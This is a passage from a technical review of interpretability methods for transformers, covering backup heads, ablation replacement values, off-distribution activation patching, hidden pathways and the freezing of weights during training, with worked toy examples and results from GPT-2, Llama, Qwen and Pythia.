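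The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions (52 counterweights and 16 relays). This shows that the 68 respond to the dose, but not that they follow a straight-line law, as Ahmad and colleagues describe them. To test the shape of the response, the researchers fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used the lines to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9 percent of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. A curve fitted to the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, after adjusting for measurement noise. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight between 1 and −1. It levels off beyond −1.

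A reliable slope can also be small. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest counterweight had a slope of −1.16, and the average margin was about 9.4. In Llama-3-8B, the neuron with the strongest slope had a slope of only −0.032, and the average margin was about 3.9, so releasing that neuron would make up less than one percent of the margin.

The study covers a single true-or-false task, read at one token position. The researchers also chose the 81 directions for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about networks in general.

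They also applied the method to GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, changing the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Head 10.0, the third name mover, was also among the seven, so a head can be a main contributor and also compensate for other heads. The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, was curved, but became nearly straight when the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the core. The remaining two heads barely responded.

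### Do backups switch on, or does ablation release them?

Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active after a component is removed, while Ahmad and colleagues describe opposition that was already present before the removal. Both accounts are compatible with fixed weights and with modularity. The two groups also agree that ablating one component at a time can give a misleading estimate of its importance, and that the network's response depends on which component was removed.

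Both groups also found that normalisation explains only a small part of the backup response. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation divisors, the documented backups kept about 80 percent of their growth. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response to normalisation in the directions they checked. They suggest that Rushing and Nanda found a larger share because deleting a signal shrinks the residual stream, whereas replacing it with the opposite signal may not.

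Gong and colleagues' data suggest that backups respond gradually rather than switching on suddenly. They scaled the name movers down in four equal steps and measured how much the model's margin fell when they then ablated a documented backup. The average drop in margin grew with each step, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. If the backups worked like B in the toy network, with the same threshold on every sentence, the drop would have stayed constant and then jumped.

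But these are averages over many sentences. If a head switched on after 10 percent removal in one sentence, 20 percent in another, and so on, the average would rise steadily even though each response was a jump. Ahmad and colleagues also used averages at each dose, so the lines they fitted have the same problem.

Even a truly straight response would not show that a component had been opposing the answer. In the proof's formula, q + (1 − q)b, the backup contributes 1 − q when b is 1. It therefore contributes nothing in the intact model, where q is 1, and all of the output when q is 0. This is a straight line with a negative slope, so the proof's dormant backup fits Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight. One of their neurons in Mistral-7B looks much like this. Its fitted baseline was 0.095 and its slope −0.093, so its fitted contribution is only 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095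 at a dose of 0.

To separate the cases, we need to know what a component contributes before and after the removal, and the shape of its response. Head 10.7 lowers the margin in the intact model, so calling it a counterweight seems right. As a group, the documented backups raise the margin by 0.57 in the intact model and by 1.68 after the removal, so they are neither fully dormant nor opposed to the answer. It would be more accurate to say that these name movers contribute less than they can while the model is intact.

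For the ten later heads in GPT-2 small, the strength of the response correlated with how well the name movers' output matched the heads' query weights (a rank correlation of 0.82), but not with how well it matched their key or value weights. One possible explanation is that the name movers influence where the later heads attend. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' proof, which concerns measurements of one component alone, because the match depends on the weights of two components.

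The papers seem to disagree about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a dormant backup whose direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012 for it, which was not reliably different from zero. Gong and colleagues zeroed three heads and measured a direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signals of two heads and measured a total effect. Removing the third name mover can't explain the difference by changing head 10.6's output, because the two heads are in the same layer. The choice of analysis may matter more. When Ahmad and colleagues used the reference convention from their larger models, all ten later heads, including 10.6, had slopes reliably different from zero.

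Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may have almost no connection to the core in the intact network and become active only after an ablation. Their results do not rule out this possibility, which they call genuine gating. Plotting each backup's contribution against the dose for individual sentences would show whether the smooth averages hide sudden jumps.

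## Can a state that never occurs naturally reveal the natural mechanism?

When a researcher zeroes a name mover, the later layers compute from a residual stream that GPT-2 small may never produce on any sentence. A state that an experiment creates but no ordinary input would is called off-distribution. If the margin falls, later components may lack the head's information, or they may be responding badly to an input unlike any in training. Only the effect of the missing information is evidence about what the head does in the intact model, and the size of the drop doesn't show which cause produced it.

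### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the additional damage "spoofing". A replacement value spoofs the later layers if it makes the model treat the prompt as a different prompt, or if it conflicts with the output of the intact components, which can make later activations incoherent. If an experimenter replaces head 9.9's output with its output from a sentence about Anna, the later layers lose "Mary" from this head and receive "Anna" instead, while other heads still write "Mary".

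An invented example shows how much the replacement value matters. A component outputs 5 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, and the model outputs that number. The damage is the average squared difference between the ablated and original outputs. In a second version of the model, a neuron N adds 3 to the output whenever the component's value is strictly between 3.5 and 4.5, which never happens on ordinary prompts.

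| Replacement | Value used | Damage without N | Damage with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Resample | 5 or 3 at random | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Optimal | 4 without N, 3.5 or 4.5 with N | 1 | 1.25 |

Without N, no constant does less damage than the mean. Resampling does twice as much damage as the mean because half the time it supplies the wrong value rather than one in between. Zeroing does far more damage because it also removes the 4 that both outputs have in common. With N, the mean does more damage than resampling because the average of two natural values may not be a natural value.

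The last row is Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation. They use gradient descent to search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. No other replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so they can't do better than the optimal one. Resampling draws its values at random, so its damage is an average over those values, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. The optimal constant also contains no information about the individual prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any damage above this minimum to spoofing.

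On the task with Mary and John, for the median attention head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeroing the component, 17.7 percent as much as resampling it and 33.0 percent as much as replacing it with its mean. By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage in standard ablations of single components.

But a low score does not make the state natural. The optimal value of 4.5 in the example never occurs on an ordinary prompt either, and gradient descent can produce any value that works. The constant can also carry information about the task as a whole. For example, if nearly all prompts have the same answer, the constant can supply it.

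### One circuit, many scores

Tests of a whole circuit replace much more of the network, because the researcher keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. The usual score is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (margin with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (margin of the full model)

Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 87 percent for their circuit, using averages as replacements. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable procedures and got scores above 100 percent and below zero. Resampling generally gave lower scores than averaging, while ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave higher scores. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

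Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's margin was close to zero on those sentences. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Some of this variation comes from asking different questions, not from damage. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so they knew the correct circuit. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection destroys the positions, but resampling replaces them with identical ones, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation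 to define the circuit and to search for it.

Later studies often found less disagreement between methods, at least when removing a few components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on maths word problems fell by 40.6 percent with zeros as the replacement values and 36.3 percent with averages. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) ablated heads in a model that had learned from its prompt to add one to every sum. The model returned to ordinary addition on every problem with each of three replacement values.

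Zero and mean ablation can also agree simply because they insert nearly the same value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two methods across many grammatical tests. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five of seven models, where the average activations were almost exactly zero, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. GPT-2, the model the field most often uses as an example, is unusually sensitive to the choice of method because its averages are often far from zero. When Gong and colleagues switched from zeros to averages in their search for backup heads, the AUC of simple ablation rose from 0.603 to 0.753. Their conditional ranking, however, was stable across four replacement rules.

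Tests that keep only a circuit are still fragile. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by replacing everything outside them with activations from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers used average activations instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model scored 0.92. They suspect that sensitivity grows with the number of connections ablated. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) warns that high scores can also mislead, since a selected set of heads may do well under zero ablation because the zeros removed interfering heads.

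### Mixing two natural states

Resampling avoids values like the 4 in the invented example, but the state as a whole can still be unnatural. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, November 2025) gives a short proof of this.

Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If an experimenter combines the first coordinate of the natural state (r, 0) with the second coordinate of the natural state (0, r), the result is (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41 percent farther out than the edge. This combination never occurs naturally, even though each coordinate's value does. The same proof extends to almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

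Replacing only the output of head 9.9 mixes two states in this way, because the other heads keep their outputs from the original sentence. Many pairs of states produce mixtures inside the natural region, so the proof doesn't show that any particular patch leaves it. Grant and colleagues therefore also measured the effects of three common methods in real models. All three moved the states further from the natural distribution than ordinary sampling variation would, but this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

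Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it has no effect on the later computation. For example, the next layer may multiply the change by weights that reduce it to zero, or it may respond only to a number's sign, not its size. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that cancels out in a layer's total output is harmless for a claim about that output, but it could invalidate a claim about the individual weights inside the layer.

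A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the answer after the intervention. In their worked example, a state has four numbers (a, b, c, d), which feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network outputs "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" otherwise. The experimenter tries to turn B states into A states by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

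| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Average of the A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

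The patch succeeds in both cases. In the first, it works only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural state. In the second, it works through unit 1, which one of the natural A states also uses. Someone who looked only at the answers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

One safeguard that Grant and colleagues suggest is to move a patched state to the nearest point among, or between, the natural A states. Here, both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A states. But a point between natural states isn't necessarily natural, and at this one the network's answer returns to "B". The safeguard therefore removes both the success that used an ordinary unit and the one that used a hidden pathway.

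### The dispute over dormant pathways

The danger is greater when the experimenter patches a direction rather than a whole component, because there are far more directions to choose from. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated it with a network that has three hidden units and simply outputs its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

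The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and the experimenter patches from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally raises their sum from 1 to 5 and splits the increase between them, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched h₃. The patch used the difference in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, to activate h₂, which is normally dormant but does affect the output.

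Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that determines which of the two name positions the name movers avoid. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the share of the margin that each patch removed. A share above 100 percent means that the wrong name scores higher than the right one on average.

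| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP even helped the model slightly. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful patch in the MLP is little evidence that training put the signal there. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components.

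Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a faulty test. In the toy network, patching h₃ is obviously correct, yet the removal lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

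That number depends on whether we rescale the direction after removing part of it, which makes it shorter. The calculation above doesn't rescale it. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and if we do the same here, the output returns to 5. But rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, so we can't use this toy network to tell whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also say that the distinction between the toy's directions is artificial, because rotating its hidden layer swaps their roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

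Wu and colleagues are more convincing about the size of the effect. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got about the same rate, compared with 70 percent in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often carry the same signal, so a single component that removes almost half of the margin matters. They also report a stronger effect for factual recall, but there they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Neither group could say how often a patch that changes the answer works through the wrong pathway, because nobody knew the right pathway for each patch.

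### Planting the wrong mechanism

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen addressed this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway has a threshold just above the highest value it receives on any test prompt, so it stays inactive and the model's decisions don't change. After a patch succeeds, the researchers can switch the pathways off. If the patch then fails, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

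Most of the 1,405,500 interventions were on two tasks. One was choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

On the gender task, measuring how far the patched state lies from the nearest natural one did worse than guessing at detecting wrong-mechanism successes in all four models, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. The wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

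Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the natural states vary in each direction, gave inconsistent results. The library *reward-lens* uses it to flag suspicious patches, with a default threshold of 2. The formula makes the average squared distance of a component's own natural outputs equal to the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, a typical natural output would be at a distance of about 28, so the threshold makes little sense unless the software rescales the distance.

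Liu and Chen's own test looks downstream of the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values in natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end. They then repeat the patched run with every neuron clamped to its range:

reliance = (margin lost by clamping) / (typical natural margin)

If a patch works through ordinary computation, clamping should change little. Among successful interventions, this test identified those that used the wrong mechanism with AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. Some of this success follows from how the researchers defined the correct label. They defined it by switching the pathway off, and for pathways made of new, normally silent units, clamping does almost the same thing.

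The experiments also support Makelov and colleagues' concern about optimisation. On the gender task, when DAS was trained with planted pathways of this visible kind present, 81 to 100 percent of its successes went through them. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural downstream activity cut that share from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the patches still succeeded in 87 to 89 percent of cases.

### What the test found in unmodified models

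In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity for more than one typical margin, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. These results favour Wu and colleagues' view that ordinary patches rarely use hidden pathways, at least on these tasks.

Liu and Chen then made the search harder by preventing DAS from using the direction it had found before or the directions along which natural states vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of those high-variance directions excluded, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes relied on out-of-range activity. The natural signal probably extended beyond the excluded directions.

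Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. About 30 percent of its successes on the "is" or "are" task relied on out-of-range activity, whether one or four main directions were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). All of these cases came from patches at the last token. Copying the whole residual stream there produced none. The neurons involved are active in ordinary runs, but the patches drove them beyond their usual values. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody planted a pathway here that could be switched off. Clamping can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the measured reliance.

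The test rarely detects a hidden pathway whose neurons all stay within their natural ranges. One type of planted pathway spreads its signal over 128 such neurons, so only their combination is unnatural, like the point (r, r) in the proof by Grant and colleagues. With the threshold used for the unmodified models, the test caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6 percent of those that involved only in-range neurons. The 0.8 percent figure is therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that use out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence against those that use only in-range neurons.

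Moving the downstream activity closer to nearby natural states before clamping helped in some cases. For in-range pathways, it gave AUCs of 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and on one Qwen task. The AUC was only 0.48 on the other Qwen task and 0.57 for GPT-2 on the gender task. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway that ran through attention at an earlier position.

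### When an unnatural state is still good evidence

Some claims don't require a natural state. If an engineer wants to know whether a direction can control a model's answer, a patch that changes the answer shows that it can, even if the change happens through a hidden pathway. The engineer still needs to test the patch on varied prompts. In an extension of their small network, Grant and colleagues show that a patched state can give the expected answer in one context and an unexpected third answer in another, where natural states would have been unaffected.

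A claim about how a model ordinarily works needs evidence that the intervention acts through computation the model also performs on ordinary inputs. For head 9.9, much of this evidence comes from ordinary runs, in which the head already copies "Mary". An ablation then only has to show that the model depends on the head's output. If replacing that output with the least damaging constant still harms performance, the later layers must use something in the output that varies between sentences. This conclusion holds even if the constant is unnatural, although some of the damage may still come from spoofing. The conclusion is stronger if a small change to the output already produces the effect, because the model's ordinary relationships are more likely to hold near the output's natural value.

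A successful patch is weaker evidence if the pathway is known only from the patch. The direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the margin, but patching the whole MLP did not. The part of that direction that varied most between sentences was also the part that has no effect through the next weights. The direction in the residual stream varied between sentences too, but it closely matched what the name movers read, and patching the whole stream had a similar effect. Both patches put the model in a state it might never reach by itself, but only the residual-stream patch supports a claim about how GPT-2 small normally finds the right name.

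## What does freezing weights during training show?

Patching and ablation disturb a network that has finished training. Freezing weights during training produces a different network, because all the other parts learn around the frozen one. Three claims about a component are easy to confuse here:

- The component must learn for an ability to appear.
- An ordinarily trained network uses the component.
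- The architecture could do without the component.

Freezing a component's weights during training directly tests whether the component must learn. It also gives some evidence about whether the architecture could do without the component, but it does not show whether a network trained without freezing uses it.

Suppose a network outputs (a + b)x, the target is 2x, and both weights start at 0. Gradient descent changes the two weights equally, so ordinary training ends with a = b = 1.

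| Training | Final a | Final b | Output | Output without a's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 2x | x |
| a frozen at 0 | 0 | 2 | 2x | 2x |
| a frozen at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2x | 1.5x |

All three networks reach the target, so a doesn't have to be trained. Freezing a at 0 is the same as leaving it out, so the architecture can reach the target without it. But removing a's term after training cuts the ordinary network's output by half, and the output of the network with a frozen at 0.5 by a quarter. When a is frozen, b compensates by reaching a different value during training, whereas a backup head compensates within a single forward pass, with no change to the weights.

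### Random query and key weights

Dong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with three partly frozen ones. In their retrieval task, the network reads up to 30 key-value pairs, then sees one of the keys again and must output its value. The k-hop task chains several such look-ups. In the memorisation task, the network must learn 262,144 random associations.

| Measure | Standard | Query and key weights frozen | Attention pattern fixed and random | MLP weights frozen |
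|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% | 100% |
| k-hop accuracy | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% | 99.89% |
| Language-modelling loss, Wikitext | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 | not reported |
| Language-modelling loss, Fineweb-edu | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 | not reported |
| Memorisation accuracy | 100% | 69% | 67% | 19% |
| Bits stored per trained parameter | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.18 | 1.13 |

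Dong and colleagues call the network with frozen query and key weights competitive at language modelling, which fits its results on Fineweb-edu better than those on Wikitext. Its loss is 0.11 higher than the standard network's on Fineweb-edu and 0.29 higher on Wikitext. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, so the frozen network gives that token about 10 percent less probability on Fineweb-edu and about 25 percent less on Wikitext, as a geometric average. With a fixed random attention pattern, the reduction is more than 60 percent on both datasets. The retrieval score also depends on the difficulty of the task, since accuracy fell sooner with frozen query and key weights than in the standard network as the number of pairs grew.

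On memorisation, the article's text assigns the figure of 1.13 bits to the network with frozen query and key weights, but its table assigns it to the one with frozen MLP weights. The table is right, because each association takes 9 bits and

bits per parameter = accuracy × 9 × 262,144 / number of trained parameters

With 19 percent accuracy and 394,880 trained parameters, this gives a score of 1.13. Freezing the MLP roughly halves the number of trained parameters, and the network also stores less in each parameter that is still trained. The standard network memorised everything, so its score of 2.98 is the highest it could have received, and its real capacity may be larger.

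Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs are largely responsible for memorisation. Their experiment shows that memorisation declines most when the MLPs can't learn. Finding out where the standard network stores its associations would require intervening on that network.

### Why frozen weights do not freeze attention

A head computes its score for attending from token i to token j as

score = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

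where W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights, xᵢ and xⱼ are the two tokens' vectors, and d is the length of the query. Freezing the weights fixes this rule but not the vectors, which keep changing during training as the embeddings, value weights and MLPs learn.

Suppose a frozen head's score is the first number in the attending token's vector times the second number in the other token's vector. The attending token's first number is 1, and the second number is 0 for both "Mary" and "John", so the head divides its attention equally between them. If training raises the second number to 3 for "Mary", the scores become 3 and 0, and the head gives "Mary" 95 percent of its attention even though its weights haven't changed.

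In the network with frozen query and key weights, Dong and colleagues found the usual two-layer induction circuit, which retrieved the right value. A network with a fixed attention pattern cannot do this, because it attends to the same positions whichever key it has to look up.

The 97.01 percent on retrieval therefore shows that the query and key weights hardly need to be trained for this task. It doesn't show that the task can be done without attention, and the 11.24 percent suggests that the attention has to depend on the input. Some tasks don't require input-dependent attention. With a fixed random attention pattern, the network classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 92.56 percent accuracy, compared with 90.55 percent for the standard network. Dong and colleagues suggest that the words of a review taken together largely reveal its sentiment. But the network still uses attention,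 because the fixed pattern moves information between positions.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) had earlier frozen much more of the network, training only the embeddings and the final matrix that produces the logits and leaving the layers between them random. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, these networks solved retrieval, two kinds of addition and parenthesis balancing perfectly. With vectors of 16 numbers, the random network scored 1.3 percent on modular addition, while a fully trained one scored 97.2 percent. Training the middle layers therefore seems to let a network solve the same tasks with far fewer dimensions. Zhong and Andreas left open whether fully trained networks use the same mechanisms as the random ones.

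Theoretical results support the same conclusion. Dong and colleagues proved that a single layer with random query and key weights can approximate any continuous causal function (one where each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens) on a bounded domain. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make even a fully random transformer reproduce a standard statistical estimator. These theorems show that suitable weights or prompts exist, but not that training will find them.

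A more direct way to test whether an architecture needs a component is to train a model without it. *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026) reports on language models with 300 million parameters that use one set of weights for both queries and keys. They performed 4.9 percent worse than the standard model. The shared weights were still trained, so this experiment tests whether a transformer needs separate weights for queries and keys, not whether those weights need training.

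### Learning around the frozen part

In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) froze components during training and, separately, removed them from networks trained normally. They trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to a three-digit number, to add two numbers modulo 113, and to count how often each token occurs in a sequence of ten. The table gives average accuracy over five runs for networks with a standard MLP.

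| Task | Attention frozen in training | MLP frozen in training | MLP removed after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 7 | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Counting | 98.3% | 96.6% | near chance |

A network can learn to count almost perfectly with its MLP frozen at random weights, but an ordinary network fails when its MLP is removed. The freezing result alone would be a poor guide to what the ordinary network uses. Part of the difference may arise because the frozen MLP still transforms the input nonlinearly, which the task may require.

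In modular addition, the network gives its answer at the equals sign, and only attention can bring the two numbers there. Without attention, it could do no better than guess, with a 1 in 113 chance of being right. Yet the network reaches 100 percent accuracy with attention frozen, so attention is indispensable here even though it doesn't have to learn. Smithline and Mascioli therefore claim too much when they describe the frozen runs as showing what attention or the MLP can do "alone".

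They also replaced the MLP with four smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to one of them. The network then learned to rely more on attention. With all the experts removed, it still had 44.3 percent accuracy on adding 7, compared with 11.9 percent for the standard design. When the router was frozen at random values, accuracy was 49.1 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. The rest of the network had adapted to an arbitrary division of the tokens.

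Final accuracy may not show how much this adaptation slows training. On modular addition, networks with a frozen router took about 33,000 passes through the data to solve the task, compared with about 10,000 when the router could learn. One of the five runs with a frozen router never solved it.

### The frozen values matter

The effect of freezing weights depends on the values they are frozen at, much as the effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Smithline and Mascioli also tested gated MLPs, which multiply two transformations of their input. When they froze these MLPs during training on modular addition, accuracy averaged 58.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. For gated MLPs split into experts, it averaged 40.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points.

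Accuracy lies between 0 and 100, so a spread this large means that some runs nearly solved the task while others almost completely failed. Smithline and Mascioli suggest that a random gated MLP occasionally provides combinations of the inputs that attention can use. A single run could have produced either result. One success shows that the component need not learn, but a failure may only mean that those random values were unhelpful.

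Depth can also cause failures. Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy of Zhong and Andreas's random transformers on ten-digit addition fell from 100 percent with two layers to 23.53 percent with eight. They attribute this to the vectors of different tokens becoming too similar as they pass through many random layers. They designed their own network with a fixed attention pattern to prevent this, and its accuracy stayed at 100 percent. But its MLPs were trainable, unlike those in the random transformers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention design.

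Frozen weights may also come from earlier training. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) froze one layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B and trained small networks around it to control a simulated robot that moves cubes. With the layer's pretrained weights, the system succeeded in 60.22 percent of attempts on average, although one of the three runs collapsed to zero. With random weights in the same layer, it succeeded in 0.89 percent. Pretraining on text evidently helped, even though the layer stayed frozen while the system learned the robot task.

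Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, froze attention weights only in a second phase of training. Their models, with 0.6 billion parameters, had already been trained on 100 billion tokens, and the second phase added 8 billion more in much longer sequences. In the models with the widest heads, retrieval scores rose by 7.35 points with attention frozen and by a further 2.32 when attention was trained too. In those with the narrowest heads, the corresponding changes were −0.01 and 2.19. So in the models with wide heads, most of the improvement came from training other parts, such as the embeddings and MLPs. The experiment doesn't show what attention had to learn from the first 100 billion tokens.

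### When training teaches a component little

Freezing a component can also seem harmless because ordinary training hardly improved it. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to classify long sequences, first from labels alone and then with all attention weights frozen at random values. They also tried self-pretraining, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of the same inputs before it learns the labels.

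| Task | Labels only | Labels only, attention frozen | Self-pretraining, then labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 50.3% | 53.5% | 72% |
| Nested list operations | 40% | 40% | 56% |
| Document matching | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Text | 65% | 65% | 89% |
| PathFinder | 67.2% | 50% | 85% |

Freezing attention had little effect on four of the five tasks, but it reduced the network to guessing on PathFinder, where it has to decide whether a path connects two points in an image. This doesn't mean that attention matters only for PathFinder, because the last column shows that the networks could do much better on the other four tasks as well. Coser and colleagues conclude that labels teach attention little in these settings, so freezing it has little effect.

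They offer a partial explanation. The network averages its outputs over all positions before it chooses a label. Take two tokens with vectors x₁ and x₂, and suppose that each position starts by attending equally to both. If each position then shifts to 60 percent attention on its own token, the outputs become

output 1 = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

output 2 = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂

Their average is still 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The label depends only on the average, so training on labels doesn't favor this shift. A reconstruction task can favor it because the task compares each output with its own token. Coser and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified model in which the attention scores don't depend on the input. Their proof covers only small changes from uniform attention, so training on labels might still produce these patterns once other changes have occurred.

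### Clamping activations during training

Some experiments control a component's activations during training instead of its weights. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen activations at set values throughout training, which they called clamping. Their small two-layer networks were given two labeled handwritten characters, then one of the characters again, and had to output its label.

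In the ordinary network, several of the eight second-layer heads had become induction heads. Removing the strongest after training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. The researchers then trained new networks with seven of the eight heads ablated from the start. Whichever head remained learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly. No particular head was necessary for learning the task, even though the ordinary network used several.

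Clamping can also supply a part in finished form, to show how quickly the others learn once it is there. Suppose a network must make the product abc equal to 1, with loss ½(1 − abc)². The strength of the training signal for a is

(1 − abc) × bc

Consider a model that learns three numbers, a, b and c, by minimizing the error ½(1 − abc)². The gradient on a has size bc(1 − abc), which is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1. If the experimenter clamps b and c at 1, the gradient is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. When all three have to learn together, progress is therefore slow at first and then sudden. Singh and colleagues traced the sudden appearance of induction heads to three parts that interact in this way: passing on the previous token, matching the current character to an earlier one, and copying the label. Adding more kinds of character delayed the matching, while adding more labels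 delayed the copying.

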